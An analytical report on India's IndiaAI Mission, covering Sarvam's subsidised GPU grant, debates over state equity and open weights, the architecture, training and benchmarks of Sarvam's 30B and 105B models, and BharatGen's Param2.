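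Sarvam's grant is the best test of these accounts. It received 4,096 H100s for six months at a total cost of ₹246.71 crore, with a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore. TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam’s Open Source Leap in AI* took the figures from IndiaAI's website, and Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* gives the same ones, adding that Yotta supplied the GPUs. The bill matches the price E2E had bid in January for a six-month reservation:

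4,096 GPUs × 24 hours × 180 days × ₹139 ≈ ₹246 crore.

The subsidy is the ordinary one too:

₹98.68 crore ÷ ₹246.71 crore = 40.0%.

That leaves ₹148 crore. The Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) puts Sarvam's "financial and compute support" at ₹246.72 crore, which is the whole bill. If Sarvam paid the ₹148 crore itself, this official figure is about two and a half times the support it received.

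More probably, the state covered 40% of the bill through the standard subsidy and the rest in the expectation of shares in the company. Pratyush Kumar, Sarvam's other co-founder, described the arrangement as computing power in exchange for equity, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. If so, both figures are correct, because 40% is the subsidy alone and 100% is everything Sarvam did not have to pay in cash.

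The 25% figure is still unexplained. A quarter of Sarvam's bill is ₹62 crore, less than the subsidy alone. The bureau, which published the two papers 17 days apart, may have been referring to other builders or to support on top of the 40%, or it may have made a mistake.

Whoever paid for it, the allotment equaled nearly a quarter of all the GPUs that the mission's providers had installed by mid-2025. Over six months it came to 17.7 million GPU-hours, about six times what DeepSeek reported for V3. By the earlier rule of thumb, and at the same speed of 400 trillion operations a second, that is enough to train a 120-billion-parameter model on about 35 trillion tokens. A real project loses much of its time to experiments and breakdowns. But even half that many tokens would be many times the 251 billion in the specially assembled collection that covers all 22 scheduled languages, so for the first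 builder, at least, Indian text was scarcer than computing power.

### What the state could ask for in return

Under the call, a builder keeps the intellectual property in its model and the government gets a perpetual licence for public use. Abhishek Singh, IndiaAI's chief executive, said the builders would sell their models while the government kept "full autonomy to use it for public good", as Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission* reported.

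Funding was to come in two stages. A builder would first get grants or computing credits as it met milestones. IndiaAI might later invest more in return for shares, on terms both sides agreed.

By June 2025 the ministry was considering taking equity in return for the GPUs themselves. *AI Firms Getting GPU Sops May See Govt at the Table* (Das, 2025) reported that, according to founders of three of the first four start-ups, the ministry might take 2–4% of each company. The start-ups had chosen to apply for grants or credits, with equity as a possible second step, but now they might have to give up shares at the first step as well.

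This could still be a good deal for a young company. Soket needed 2,000 GPUs for its 120-billion-parameter model and was willing to give up a stake for them, according to *MeitY may seek equity in exchange for subsidised GPU access*. The article cites industry estimates that 2,000 GPUs would cost $2.5 million to $10 million for a year, even at subsidised prices. Those estimates look low, because at the subsidised price of $0.80 an hour that the article also gives, running 2,000 GPUs all year would cost $14 million. Of the four start-ups, only Sarvam had raised money even on the scale of the industry estimates, so a 40% discount would have been of limited use to the other three.

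Some investors worried about conflicts of interest between the state and a company's private shareholders. Owning part of one builder also gives the state a reason to favour it when ministries buy AI services, though the reason is weak if the stake is only a few per cent. By 2026 the government expected to hold 1–2% of Sarvam, according to The Free Press Journal's *Centre may take 1-2% stake in AI startup Sarvam*.

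There was a louder argument about whether the models should be open. The terms given in Janmabhumi did not require builders to publish their model weights. The Morning Context's *Should Sarvam AI open-source its models after getting government support?* quotes a critic who contrasted Sarvam with DeepSeek, which had released its model after spending only private money. Paras Chopra, founder of the software company Wingify, made a similar complaint. Kumar answered that the state was getting equity, and that Sarvam would also build public-interest applications and lower the cost of inference in India. Sarvam then promised to release the models under permissive licences.

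Chopra's argument was more convincing. An investor who receives shares at a fair price has no special claim to the product, but Kumar's answer applies to at most the ₹148 crore. The other ₹98.68 crore was a subsidy, and taxpayers could reasonably ask for something in return. A government licence would let ministries use the model. Open weights would also help the other start-ups and universities the mission was set up to support.

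### Training from scratch or adapting an open model

Training Indian models from scratch was a debatable choice, because good foreign ones were free to download. A team can take a model with open weights, continue training it on Indian text, and then tune it for particular tasks, which takes far less computing than starting from scratch. Many such projects could be done with 5,000 GPU-hours, and Sarvam was allotted about 3,500 times that.

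The call was for models "trained on diverse and representative Indian datasets", a requirement that could be met by building a model from scratch or adapting an existing one. By September, however, the ministry wanted to encourage models built from scratch, according to Das.

Officials and builders gave several reasons for starting from scratch. Jain and Thakur argue that a bias in a foundation model spreads to every application built on it, and that dependence on foreign models limits India's ability to ensure transparency. When Sarvam was selected, Raghavan said the company would build its models from scratch and that companies would be able to use AI "without sending their data beyond borders", as Lokmat Times' *Sarvam AI selected to build India’s 1st artificial intelligence foundational model* reported.

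The point about data is weak, because a company can also run an adapted open model on its own machines in India. The point about bias is stronger, because a developer who adapts a model usually cannot see all the text it was trained on and can correct only the faults that turn up. The developer also inherits the tokenizer, which may handle Odia or Santali poorly, and replacing it means retraining part of the model.

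The best argument for training from scratch is that it gives India teams that know how to build a large model. India can keep using weights it has already downloaded, but their maker can keep the next version private. Those teams could then continue the work on their own. The Department of Science and Technology (DST), which launched BharatGen, wanted the project to publish "detailed technical recipes" along with its models so that other Indian teams could learn from them, according to DST's *Launch of BharatGen*.

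The case for adapting free foreign models starts from the shortage of text in Indian languages. Because of it, a large model trained from scratch in India has to learn most of its facts and reasoning from English, much of it from the same public web pages that foreign developers use. The builder pays to repeat work that others have done and given away. The result may be less distinctively Indian than its supporters hope, and the foreign models will have improved by the time it is ready. The money might do more good if spent on scanning books, recording speech and testing models in Indian languages, which would also help anyone who later trains from scratch.

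Vaishnaw's preference for smaller models does not settle whether India should build its own models or adapt existing ones, because small models can be made either way. Jain and Thakur favour small models for farming, health and education because they need less data and energy, but they want large Indian models underneath them. In 2025, adapting was the stronger choice for someone who only wanted a working service in Marathi by the following year. Building means accepting a worse or more expensive product for some years in exchange for the ability to make the next one. A government could reasonably consider that trade, but it is a better reason to fund a few serious attempts than to fund a dozen.

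Few Indian teams had much experience building AI models. Sarvam had released Sarvam-1, with 2 billion parameters, and Sarvam-M, with 24 billion. Fractal launched Fathom-R1-14B in May 2025, according to Analytics India Magazine (AIM). BharatGen's Param-1 worked in English and Hindi. Jain and Thakur also mention smaller models from the private companies CoRover and Zoho, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Sarvam and Soket promised models with 120 billion parameters, five times as many as Sarvam-M had.

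Das (2025), in *Sarvam AI Charts Full-Stack Future With Model, Apps*, reported that by June 2025 Sarvam faced criticism over its government support and its technical approach. Kumar replied that Sarvam was "not just a model builder" and also had applications to sell. This was a reasonable business plan, since a company that sells services can survive if its model falls behind, but the ministry had given Sarvam 4,096 GPUs to build a model.

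## Sarvam's 30B and 105B models

At the India AI Impact Summit on 18 February 2026, Sarvam presented two language models it had built with its government GPUs, with about 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. It published the weights in early March under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone run, change and sell the models without paying Sarvam. In Sarvam's own tests, the 105B roughly matched foreign open-weight models of its size. An outside benchmarking firm tested both models in April and scored them well below comparable foreign models. Sarvam released a much improved 105B in November.

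At the launch, Pratyush Kumar called the 105B "cheaper than Gemini Flash... while delivering better performance on many benchmarks", according to *Sarvam AI Launches 30B & 105B Models, Claims Edge Over Global Rivals*, which also reports that Sarvam claimed an edge over DeepSeek-R1. ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models* specifies that the Google model was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sarvam AI's blog post *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* gives the fullest technical account. The model cards, the descriptions that accompany the weights, list that post as the work to cite.

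### How a mixture of experts works

Both models use a mixture-of-experts design, which lets a developer make a model larger without greatly increasing the computation needed to process each token.

A language model is a stack of layers, and each token passes through them as a list of numbers (4,096 in the 105B). In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward network transforms each token separately. The feed-forward network usually holds most of the layer's parameters. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token goes through the whole feed-forward network, while a mixture of experts replaces it with many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

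The model card for the larger model, Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b-fp8*, gives the dimensions. In a typical layer of the 105B:

1. A small component called the router takes the token's 4,096 numbers and calculates a score between 0 and 1 for each of 128 experts.
2. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token. The other 120 do nothing.
3. The layer adds up the eight results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores, and multiplies the sum by 2.5.
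4. The layer adds the result from a ninth expert, which processes every token.

In the usual form of this design, the output for a token x is

y = E_shared(x) + 2.5 × Σ gᵢ·Eᵢ(x),

where the sum runs over the eight chosen experts, Eᵢ(x) is the result from expert i, and gᵢ is its score divided by the total of the eight scores.

The router and the experts learn together how to divide the work, without engineers assigning subjects, and the resulting division rarely matches topics a person would name, such as Tamil or chemistry. The main danger is that the router sends most tokens to a few experts while the rest learn nothing. To counter this, Sarvam scored each expert independently, instead of dividing a fixed total among all 128, and added a correction to the scores that evens out the load.

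Each expert in the 105B has about 25 million parameters, assuming the usual three matrices of 4,096 by 2,048, so the 128 experts in a layer have 3.2 billion. Vultr, a cloud company that offers the model, lists 32 layers, which puts roughly 100 billion of the model's parameters in the experts. Each token uses nine experts per layer, or about 7 billion parameters across all layers. Attention and other parts add about 3 billion, for a total consistent with the model card's figure of 10.3 billion active parameters.

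Reports from the launch gave about 9 billion active parameters for the 105B, which was slightly low, and 1 billion for the 30B. Sarvam AI's model card for the 30B, *sarvam-30b-gguf*, lists 2.4 billion, not counting the table that turns tokens into numbers. The lower figure made the 30B seem to need much less computing power than it does.

The design saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. At one byte per parameter, the 105B model takes up about 105 GB, more than one H100 can hold, and the instructions on the model card split it across two GPUs.

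### The two designs

The total parameter counts and the 30B's context length in the table come from *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), a report by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Context length is the amount of text a model can handle at once.

| | Sarvam 30B | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 32B | 106B |
| Active parameters per token | 2.4B | 10.3B |
| Layers | 19 | 32 |
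| Experts used in a layer | 6 of 128, plus 1 shared | 8 of 128, plus 1 shared |
| Training text, tokens | 16 trillion | 12 trillion |
| Context length, tokens | 65,000 | 128,000 |
| Attention | Grouped-query | Multi-head latent |

The two kinds of attention save memory in different ways. A model stores some intermediate results for every token it has read so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token it writes. With long documents and many users, these results can fill a GPU's memory. Attention runs as many parallel "heads", each of which picks up different patterns in the text. In the 30B, each layer keeps four sets of stored results, each shared by a group of heads. The 105B goes further and stores a compressed summary that all 64 heads use. The dimensions in its model card imply that each layer stores 576 numbers per token, compared with about 20,000 for ordinary attention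 of the same size.

Sarvam also built a new tokenizer for all 22 scheduled languages and their 12 scripts. Sarvam says it needs fewer tokens per word than the tokenizers of other open models, with the biggest gains in Odia, Santali and Manipuri. This adds to the efficiency gains from Sarvam's rewritten inference software. On an H100, Sarvam measured three to six times the output of a Qwen3 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and up to ten times for Indian-language text when it included the tokenizer's efficiency.

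According to NVIDIA, its engineers' work with Sarvam on the software doubled the 30B model's speed on the H100, and moving to the newer Blackwell chips with more compact number formats doubled it again.

### How Sarvam trained them

Pre-training had three phases: a long main run, a second phase called mid-training, and a final one to extend the context length. The training text included code, web pages, specialised knowledge, mathematics and material in several languages. After a series of trials, Sarvam chose a mixture that favoured reasoning, factual knowledge and software. It gave "a substantial portion" of the multilingual training to the ten most widely spoken Indian languages but did not say how much.

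That portion could have been very large only if it included translated, machine-written or repeated text, since the 251-billion-token collection for all 22 languages would make up only 2% of the 105B model's training text. Sarvam generated synthetic text for every category, but the two models must still have learned most of their science and programming from English and code.

After pre-training, Sarvam fine-tuned the models on example questions and answers. It started with questions from open datasets but found most of them too easy and too similar, so it wrote harder ones to fill the gaps. It also recorded long sequences of actions in simulated environments and real code repositories to teach the models to use tools.

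The last stage was reinforcement learning. The model tries a problem several times, a program or a set of written criteria scores each attempt, and training makes the better-than-average attempts more likely. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, the training signal is roughly

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (average reward of the group).

When every attempt at a problem succeeds, or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from it. Sarvam therefore removed problems that the model always or never solved, and spent more attempts on those at the edge of its ability. The problems covered mathematics, coding, science, web search and tool use. A program can often check results in these areas, but an answer to a question in Marathi about a family dispute is harder to score.

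### What "trained from scratch" covers

Sarvam trained both models from scratch. Its earlier model, Sarvam-M, was adapted from Mistral Small, a French open-weight model, as Artificial Analysis notes. Sarvam reports that it developed the new models' architecture, data preparation and reinforcement-learning software in-house, and did all the training in India on GPUs from the mission.

Many of the ideas behind the models came from published work by Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek introduced the 105B's form of attention and the group-based method of reinforcement learning, and MiniMax introduced the variant of that method that Sarvam followed. The instructions on the 105B's model card use a program written for GLM-4.5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to read the model's tool requests. A user's compressed copy of the smaller model, *Sarvam-30B — IQ2_M GGUF (Indic Calibrated)*, lists its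 architecture as "bailingmoe2", the label for a model family from China's Ant Group. Software uses the label only to arrange the parameters, so it is not evidence that Sarvam copied any parameters. Developers everywhere borrow published designs, and a team that can use them in a new model has learned most of what the mission wanted it to learn.

The synthetic text raises a more serious doubt, because Sarvam does not name the models that generated it. If they were foreign, Sarvam's models may have inherited some of their tendencies and errors. Avoiding this was one argument for training from scratch. Sarvam also used open-source models to sort its reinforcement-learning problems by difficulty, which matters much less.

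Sarvam published the weights but not the training data. It has not listed its sources or given the share of text in each language, so nobody outside the company can check how much of the data is Indian. Officials had argued that Indian models would be more transparent than foreign ones. Sarvam is more open than OpenAI and Google, which don't release the weights of their main models, but it discloses about as little about its data as the Chinese developers whose models anyone can download.

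Sarvam describes its safety methods but gives no results. It wrote a list of risks, including some specific to India, and an internal statement of how the models should behave, based on those that leading developers have published. It then used an automated search to find prompts that got round the models' safeguards, and trained the models on safe answers to them. Sarvam doesn't report in the post or the model cards how often the finished models still fail, which is a large omission for models it is selling to banks and government departments.

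### What the training cost

The earlier rule of thumb also works for a mixture of experts, provided only the active parameters count. For the two models it gives

105B: 6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 7.4 × 10²³ operations

30B: 6 × 2.4 billion × 16 trillion ≈ 2.3 × 10²³ operations.

The two estimates add up to about 9.7 × 10²³ operations. At the 400 trillion operations a second assumed earlier, one H100 would need about 515,000 hours to train the 105B model and 160,000 to train the 30B, or 675,000 in total. If all 105 billion parameters had been active, the larger model alone would have taken more than 5 million hours.

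By this estimate, pre-training the two models used less than 4% of the 17.7 million GPU-hours in Sarvam's grant, which is about a week of running all 4,096 H100s.

The assumed speed may be too high, because mixture-of-experts models lose time moving tokens between GPUs. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.8 million GPU-hours, so its GPUs averaged about 330 trillion operations a second. At that speed, Sarvam would have needed about 830,000 GPU-hours. Even at a quarter of the assumed speed, pre-training would account for only 15% of the grant.

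The rest could have gone on trial runs, failed runs, synthetic text, reinforcement learning and Sarvam's speech models. Reinforcement learning can take a lot of computing power because the model has to generate many attempts. Some GPUs may also have arrived late or stood idle. Sarvam has not published a breakdown, and a public subsidy of ₹98.68 crore is a good reason to ask for one. If the GPUs were available throughout, a shortage of computing power did not limit the size of the final models.

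One of Sarvam's co-founders put the cost of the models at $25–30 million. Before the subsidy, the GPUs cost ₹246.71 crore, or $26 million at the November 2026 exchange rate and a little more at 2025 rates, when the rupee was stronger. The co-founder's figure therefore probably covers the unsubsidized cost of the GPUs and little or nothing for salaries and data.

That figure is not comparable with DeepSeek's $5.6 million for V3's main training run. At ₹139 an hour, the 675,000 GPU-hours for Sarvam's two final runs cost ₹9.4 crore, or about $1 million. These runs cost much less than DeepSeek's because they needed only about 30% as many operations and the mission's GPUs were cheap.

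### Reasoning and coding in Sarvam's own tests

The table shows part of the comparison that Sarvam published with the weights. GPT-OSS-120B is an open-weight model from OpenAI, GLM-4.5-Air is from Z.ai and Qwen3-Next-80B is from Alibaba. All three are close in size to the 105B. The DeepSeek-R1 scores are for the updated May 2025 version.

| Test | Sarvam 105B | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-Next-80B | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
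|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 81.7 | 80.8 | 81.4 | 82.7 | 85.0 | 82.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78.7 | 80.1 | 75.0 | 77.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |
| AIME 25 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 72.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (short programs) | 71.7 | 72.3 | 59.5 | 68.7 | 73.3 | 61.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 45.0 | 50.6 | 57.6 | 34.5 | 57.6 | 48.9 |
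| Tau2 (customer service with tools) | 68.3 | 65.8 | 53.2 | 55.0 | 62.0 | 49.7 |

Sarvam's launch claims were fair but limited. In its comparison with larger models, the 105B beat DeepSeek-R1 on five of the nine tests and lost on the other four, and it had the same record against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its biggest win over R1, 49.5 to 3.2, was on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, a task DeepSeek had not designed R1 for. This was a good result for a small company's first large model, but both rivals dated from 2025, and DeepSeek, Google and others had since released better models.

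Some of the scores are unreliable. The blog post gives Qwen3-Next 34.46 on SWE-bench Verified, while a user's copy of the full model card, Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*, gives 60.9. With the higher figure, the 105B would rank last of the four similar-sized models at repairing software. For the 30B, the post's table gives 80.0 on AIME 25, but its text and the model card give 88.3, which is also the 105B's score. The lower figure is more believable, since the 30B trails the 105B by about 12 points on both editions of another mathematics competition in the same tables.

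The 30B compared better with similar-sized models at writing short programs than at other tasks. It scored 70.0 on LiveCodeBench, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B at 66.0, but trailed Qwen on graduate-level science, 66.5 to 73.4. Z.ai's GLM-4.7-Flash beat it by 59.2 to 34.0 at fixing real software and by 79.5 to 45.7 at customer service.

Sarvam also tested the models on questions written after their training data ended in June 2025, so they could not have memorised the answers. In a February 2026 contest on the programming site Codeforces, in a division for less experienced programmers, the 105B solved six of eight problems at the first attempt and the 30B solved four. On a January 2026 paper of JEE Main, an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, the 105B got 70 of 75 questions right at the first attempt. It cannot process images, so Google's Gemini 3 Pro described the diagrams for it.

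### How well they handle Indian languages

Sarvam reports that in Indian languages, the 105B won 90% of its comparisons with other models and the 30B won 89%. The company wrote 110 questions in English, 50 of them general conversation and the rest on science, mathematics and coding. It had them translated into all 22 scheduled languages, in both the native script and Latin letters, for a total of 4,840 questions. Google's Gemini 3 then compared pairs of answers on fluency, correct use of language and script, usefulness and length. To assess usefulness, it was given reference answers written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

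Including Latin script was a good decision because many Indians type in it. The test is a weaker measure of whether the answers are right, since three of its four criteria concern how an answer is written. On science, mathematics and coding, the 30B won 87% of its comparisons and the 105B won 84%, although the 105B is clearly better at these subjects in English. Natural writing in the right script therefore seems to affect the results more than correct reasoning does. No native speakers judged the answers, and translated questions have the same weakness as translated training text.

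MILU, which Sarvam did not design, tests models on Indian subjects in Indian languages. The 30B scored 76.8, which is good for its size and second among the eight models in Sarvam's table. Qwen3-30B, a Chinese model that anyone could download, scored 82.6. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out that Sarvam reports no MILU score for the 105B. The review also found that Indian developers had not settled on a common language test, which makes it easy for each developer to lead on its own test.

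*IndicDBBench* (2026) tested how well models turn everyday questions into database queries. On a sample of 500 tasks, the 105B got 20.0% right in English and an average of 13.0% in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu, so it still did worse in Indian languages despite its training on them. The drop of 7.0 points was far smaller than the 18.6 points for Google's Gemma 3 27B, but slightly larger than for two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna (6.5) and GPT-5.4 Mini (6.1). The comparison slightly favours Sarvam, because a model that scores only 20% in English has less room to fall.

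Sarvam's tests cover 22 languages, but the company promises support for only ten, plus English, in its customer documentation, *Sarvam-105B*. Santali and Bodo speakers get a more efficient tokenizer, but Sarvam does not promise support for their languages.

### The independent results

Artificial Analysis gave the 105B 18 points on its Intelligence Index, an average of scores on ten tests in English, and the 30B 12. Sarvam-M had scored 8. The results for other open-weight models were higher:

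| About 100B parameters | Score | About 30B parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33 | GLM-4.7-Flash | 30 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 27 | Nemotron Cascade 2 30B | 28 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 23 | Qwen3 30B | 22 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 22 | Qwen3 32B | 17 |
| Sarvam 105B | 18 | Sarvam 30B | 12 |

When the firm introduced this generation of the index at the start of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led with 51 and the best open-weight model scored 42.

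Artificial Analysis notes in Sarvam's favour that its larger rivals activate more parameters per token, which is true of GLM-4.5-Air but not of GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B activates only about 5 billion, half as many as Sarvam's 105B model, and scored almost twice as high. In Sarvam's own table, the 105B and GPT-OSS-120B scored nearly the same.

The choice of tests explains much of the difference. Sarvam's list leans towards mathematics and short coding tasks, where software can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. It also includes tests that no longer distinguish between good models, such as Math500, on which all four similar-sized models scored between 97.0 and 98.6. The index gives more weight to long tasks and factual recall. On a hard test of computer terminal use, the 105B completed 1.5% of the tasks, compared with 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air.

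Both models also often gave wrong answers instead of declining to answer. In the firm's test of factual knowledge, a model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing if it declines, on a scale from −100 to 100. The 105B scored −60 and the 30B −72, which means they got at least 60% and 72% of the questions wrong, respectively. A bank or ministry using either model would need to supply the facts from its own documents.

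The 105B did better on practical tasks that involve several steps and tools. It scored 25 on the firm's index of such tasks, ahead of GLM-4.5-Air (21) and INTELLECT-3 (20). This supports Sarvam's own result for customer service, which is the best supported of its launch claims.

### The November upgrade

On 22 November 2026 Sarvam released new weights for the 105B, called Sarvam-105B-1711, with the same number of parameters. *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026) reports that in Sarvam's internal tests, the average score on eight tests of conversational agents rose from 42.6 to 73.9, and the score for Indian languages rose from 30.1 to 79.1. Part of the gain may reflect a choice of tests that suited the new version. But 30.1 is surprisingly low for a model that Sarvam had advertised as winning 90% of its comparisons in Indian languages, so either the new test is much harder or the old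 one missed serious faults.

The upgrade also made the model easier to run. A version compressed to about four bits per parameter takes up 65 GB, so it fits on a single workstation card with 96 GB of memory. A hospital or district office could keep such a machine on site, which makes local control more practical than it was when the model needed two H100s.

Sarvam now compares its upgraded 105B model with the "Flash-Lite" class, named after Google's cheapest line. *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* (Kanchwala) lists its score as 73.9, about level with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 74.0 and ahead of OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna at 66.3. These figures come from a user's post on X, and according to the model card, the results are from internal testing.

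Sarvam charges ₹10 per million input tokens and ₹25 per million output tokens, an introductory rate that runs to the end of 2026. Kanchwala repeats a claim that ₹25 is $0.15, but it is about $0.26. The $0.15 is the average price for input and output tokens combined, which Faisal (2026), in *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model*, gives as ₹13.75. That average matches a mix of three input tokens for every output token. Sarvam says its price is less than a fifth of Google's.

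The new version had no outside score on general ability by late November. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam*, the firm's page on the company, listed the 105B without a result on the current index. In August Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, reported that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52 on the index, level with GPT-5.6 Luna and one point behind Chinese open-weight models many times its size. The index may have changed since April, so that score is not directly comparable with Sarvam's 18. Still, an Indian company that wanted the most capable model for a single GPU would probably have chosen a Chinese one. The best closed models were further ahead. Sarvam's upgraded model is a reasonable choice for cheap, fast conversations in the larger Indian languages, and most of its customers are in that market.

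### Who uses them

Most users reach the models through Sarvam's own products. The 30B powers Samvaad, a service for automated phone calls and chats, and the 105B powers Indus, an assistant that can search the web. In November Sarvam launched Prism, a decision-making model for businesses that is built on the 105B and responds in 44 milliseconds, according to Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Unveils Prism Decision-Making Model With 44ms Response Time*.

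Developers who downloaded the weights in March had some trouble running them. vLLM, a popular program for serving models, did not yet support them, so users had to install a modified version or apply a patch from Sarvam. The compressed 105B also crashed the server unless they changed a setting. Another complaint was that the models reason at length before answering. The user who compressed the 30B found that it typically wrote 500 to 2,000 tokens of reasoning first. On Sarvam's own service, reasoning counts towards a default limit of 2,048 tokens, and the company warns customers that a low limit can run out before the answer appears.

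Few people downloaded the models from AIKosh, the government's repository. By 1 December 2026, nine months after the release, the page for the larger model, Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b* (2026), showed 764 downloads, and the Sarvam AI page for the 30B showed 221. Hugging Face, the American site where most developers look for open models, recorded 1,399 downloads of one compressed version of the 105B in a single month. These counts are a weak measure of use, because one download can serve a single student or a bank with millions of customers, but they suggest that the start-ups and universities meant to benefit from open Indian weights had not yet adopted them in large numbers.

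## BharatGen's Param2 and the other Indian models

BharatGen, the builder with the mission's largest grant, presented its new model, Param2, on the same day as Sarvam. Param2 has 17 billion parameters and covers English and all 22 scheduled languages. In BharatGen's own tests, it beat four small foreign models at most tasks in Indian languages but trailed some of them in general knowledge and arithmetic. Its licence forbids commercial use. By the end of November 2026, Avataar, Soket, ZenteiQ and Chariot had also released models with the mission's support, but they published few results. Up to six of the 12 builders had not released any models.

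### A consortium that belongs to the public

BharatGen began as a research project of the Department of Science and Technology (DST) with seven institutions. It now has nine: the Indian Institutes of Technology in Bombay, Madras, Kanpur, Hyderabad, Mandi and Kharagpur, two institutes of information technology in Hyderabad and Delhi, and the Indian Institute of Management in Indore. According to IIT Bombay's *The BharatGen Initiative*, they work through the BharatGen Technology Foundation, a non-profit company that can earn money but cannot legally pay it out to its owners. IIT Bombay puts the public funding at ₹1,293 crore, of which ₹1,058 crore comes from MeitY. MeitY's share is about ₹69 crore more than the grant reported in 2025, and IIT Bombay does not explain the difference.

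At the summit, BharatGen's chief executive, Rishi Bal, accused foreign firms of price dumping. In *This Isn't Day One Of AI; It Is Hour One*, an interview with Anzar and Shivam (2026), he gave two reasons for a national model. One is guaranteed access, by which he means having a secure supply, knowing what went into the model, and being able to repair it. The other is what he calls "Indianness", meaning that the model should handle Indian languages and customs and not answer from an American point of view.

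Bal doubts that even a foreign model with open weights guarantees access. He is partly right, since an Indian university would depend on the model's developer for the next version, though it can keep and retrain weights it has already downloaded.

A consortium without investors can also do work that a start-up would struggle to justify, such as supporting languages with few paying customers, like Bodo and Dogri, and publishing unflattering results. Bal said BharatGen once made a weak benchmark harder, although its own model then came second. BharatGen's pilot projects include Krishi Saathi, a WhatsApp service that gives farmers spoken advice on crops and pests, and e-VikrAI, which turns a seller's photograph of a product into an online listing.

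### From Param-1 to Param2

BharatGen's model card, *Param2 17B A2.4B Thinking*, describes a mixture of experts, the design that Sarvam also uses. After an ordinary first layer, each token goes through six of 64 experts, plus two shared experts that process every token. BharatGen says the shared experts hold what the languages have in common and help with sentences that switch between them, but it reports no experiment that tests this.

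BharatGen calls the ordinary first layer and the two shared experts innovations, but DeepSeek used both in 2024. DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has 64 experts plus two shared ones, uses six of the 64 for each token, and activates 2.4 billion parameters. Param2 has a different kind of attention, fewer layers and different training data. Borrowing a tested design was sensible for a team whose best-known earlier model was small and dense.

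The figures for Param-1 come from *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* and cover its first two training phases.

| | Param-1 | Param2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 2.9B | 17B |
| Active parameters per token | 2.9B | 2.4B |
| Languages | English, Hindi | English and the 22 scheduled languages |
| Context length, tokens | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Training text, tokens | 7 trillion | 22 trillion |
| Share in Indian languages | 36% | 16% |
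| Code and mathematics | Filtered out | 25% |

Param2 has almost six times as many parameters as Param-1 but uses slightly less computation per token. At two bytes per parameter, it needs about 34 GB of memory, so it fits on a single L40S, one of the cheaper chips in the shared pool.

BharatGen probably also switched to its own tokenizer for Param2, since both the tokenizer and the model have vocabularies of 128,000 entries. It had trained Param-1 with a tokenizer from Nvidia's Nemotron models, even though it had built its own. In BharatGen's measurements, its own tokenizer averaged 1.75 tokens per Odia word, while two Nemotron tokenizers averaged more than 17.

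Param2's most obvious weakness is its short context length. BharatGen advertises "long-context understanding", but the model handles only 4,096 tokens, which is under 3,000 words of English, and its reasoning has to fit within that limit. Sarvam's 30B, which activates the same number of parameters, handles 65,000 tokens. BharatGen promised a 128,000-token version "soon".

### The training text

BharatGen publishes a breakdown of its training text by type, which Sarvam does not.

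| Text | Phase 1, trillion tokens | Phase 2, trillion tokens | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.50 | 2.50 | 50% |
| Code | 1.83 | 2.46 | 19% |
| Indian languages, including Hindi | 2.50 | 1.00 | 16% |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.77 | 5% |
| Instructions, reasoning and technical text | 0.85 | 1.35 | 10% |

The true share of Indian languages may be a little higher, since some of the instructions could be in Hindi or Tamil, but it is still less than half of Param-1's. IIT Bombay describes BharatGen's models as "trained heavily on Hindi and other Indian languages", which fits Param-1 better than Param2. The amount of Indian-language data did grow, from 2.5 trillion tokens to 3.5 trillion, and BharatGen needed the English, code and mathematics to build a model that could reason.

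The 3.5 trillion tokens are about 14 times the size of the collection specially assembled for the 22 languages, so BharatGen must have translated, generated or repeated much of its text. The model card does not give the proportion of each.

Foreign companies can do this too. Nvidia has produced about 2.8 trillion tokens of translated text in the 22 languages, almost as much as all the Indian-language text used to train Param2. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how Nvidia added such text to one of its open models. Indian builders can no longer count on having more text than foreign rivals, but they could have better text. Bal said BharatGen was working with publishers, community radio stations and owners of old books.

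### Nvidia's part in the training

BharatGen trained Param2 in 24 days on Nvidia H100s. It used Nvidia's NeMo Curator to clean the data, NeMo for pre-training and NeMo RL for later training, according to Puri's *India Fuels Its AI Mission With NVIDIA*. ETV Bharat reports that BharatGen also managed its machines with Nvidia's Base Command Manager.

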